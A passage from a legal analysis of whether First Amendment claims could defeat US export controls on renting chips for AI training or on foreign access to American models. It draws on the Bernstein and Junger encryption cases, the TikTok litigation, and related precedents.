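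Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. During the case, the government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules but kept the licence requirement. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline once a case reached the President, and no meaningful supervision by courts. The majority therefore held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before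 speaking. The dissenting judge thought the code was mainly a tool for encrypting messages.

That September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000 Commerce relaxed the rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code if they told the government where to find it. The case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

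Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code without a licence, but would need one to export the same software in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also said that judges must consider what the code does when it runs, and called for intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back for reconsideration under the relaxed export rules.

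*Junger* still stands, but it helps exporters much less than the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion would have. *Junger* protects source code as speech but lets the government, with a good enough reason, regulate what the code does.

### Is renting computing power speech?

A customer that rents chips to train a model sends code and data to a server and gets a file of numbers back. The code is speech under *Junger*, but § 744.24 restricts the machines that run it, which can also be used to forecast weather or design drugs. The section does not stop a Chinese company from writing, publishing or sending its training code.

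A challenger could reply that the government may not cut off speech by controlling what people need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it wrote that creating and distributing information counts as speech. Training a model also creates information, and BIS's threshold, like the tax, affects only a few large developers.

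The government would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop used for prostitution. A general law about non-expressive activity does not trigger the First Amendment just because it affects someone who speaks. Minnesota's tax was aimed at the press, whereas BIS's threshold is based on processing speed, regardless of what the customer produces.

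BIS's exemption for recommender systems complicates this argument. The Supreme Court treats curating a feed as expression, so a challenger could say BIS favors that kind of expression over a chatbot's text. TikTok made a similar argument about the divestiture law's exclusion for apps that publish product and travel reviews. The justices did not decide the issue, because the exclusion applied only to apps the President might add later. BIS's exemption is part of the control, so a court could not avoid the question as easily. BIS would answer that it distinguished the systems by their security risk, not their message, and that answer would probably succeed.

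The reasoning in *Junger* fits finished models poorly, because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code. The law on chatbots' answers is also unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that its chatbots' output was speech.

Courts would probably treat renting chips for training as commerce. If they did apply the First Amendment, they would most likely use intermediate scrutiny.

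### Whose rights would be at stake

A Chinese company in Beijing probably could not raise a First Amendment claim, even if it rented a server in Virginia. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and it repeated this in the TikTok case. Srinivasan explained that the rule applies even when the foreign speaker addresses Americans.

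ByteDance's American subsidiaries are better placed, because the D.C. Circuit recognised that TikTok Inc., a California company, had rights of its own despite its Chinese parent. A subsidiary with engineers in California could argue that a restriction stopped it from building and publishing its own model, though it would have to show that the work was really its own.

An American cloud provider has First Amendment rights too, but it seldom expresses anything through a customer's training run. It does not choose or edit the results the way TikTok chooses videos. It could try to assert its customers' rights instead, but that would not help if the customers have no First Amendment rights.

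Americans who use a Chinese chatbot could argue that BIS is violating their right to receive information from abroad by restricting the chips the chatbot runs on. They could cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from foreign countries. The government would cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which professors who wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist lecture failed to overturn the government's refusal to admit him to the country. The users would also have to prove that the chatbot disappeared because of the control, and its owner might be able to keep it running on Chinese chips or on clusters below the threshold. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court said that the number of causal steps between a law and a burden on speech may affect whether the First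 Amendment applies.

### The best case for each side

The government's case would be strongest against a company in Beijing that wants 10,000 chips to train a model. The customer has no First Amendment rights, the rule limits hardware, and the stated concern is weapons and cyberattacks. Even under intermediate scrutiny, BIS could choose licensing over a milder measure such as customer reporting, and courts would give its security judgment considerable respect.

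A challenger would have a much stronger case if Congress passed the House version of RASA and BIS used it to require licences for foreigners' access to an American company's finished model. The company would be an American speaker in the United States. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects Americans who address foreign audiences, and struck down rules on certifying educational films for export. If a court accepted that the model's answers were the company's speech, the company could also revive the argument from *Bernstein*, because ECRA still sets no firm deadline for the President to decide a licence application and still excludes ordinary APA suits.

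The government could answer that it was restricting dangerous capabilities, not opinions, and *Junger* supports that distinction. The answer would be convincing for a model that could carry out cyberattacks, but much less so if BIS required a licence for every model and every foreign user. Congress could reduce the risk by adding a firm deadline for licence decisions and a route to court, as it did for challenges in the TikTok law. Neither version of RASA does this.
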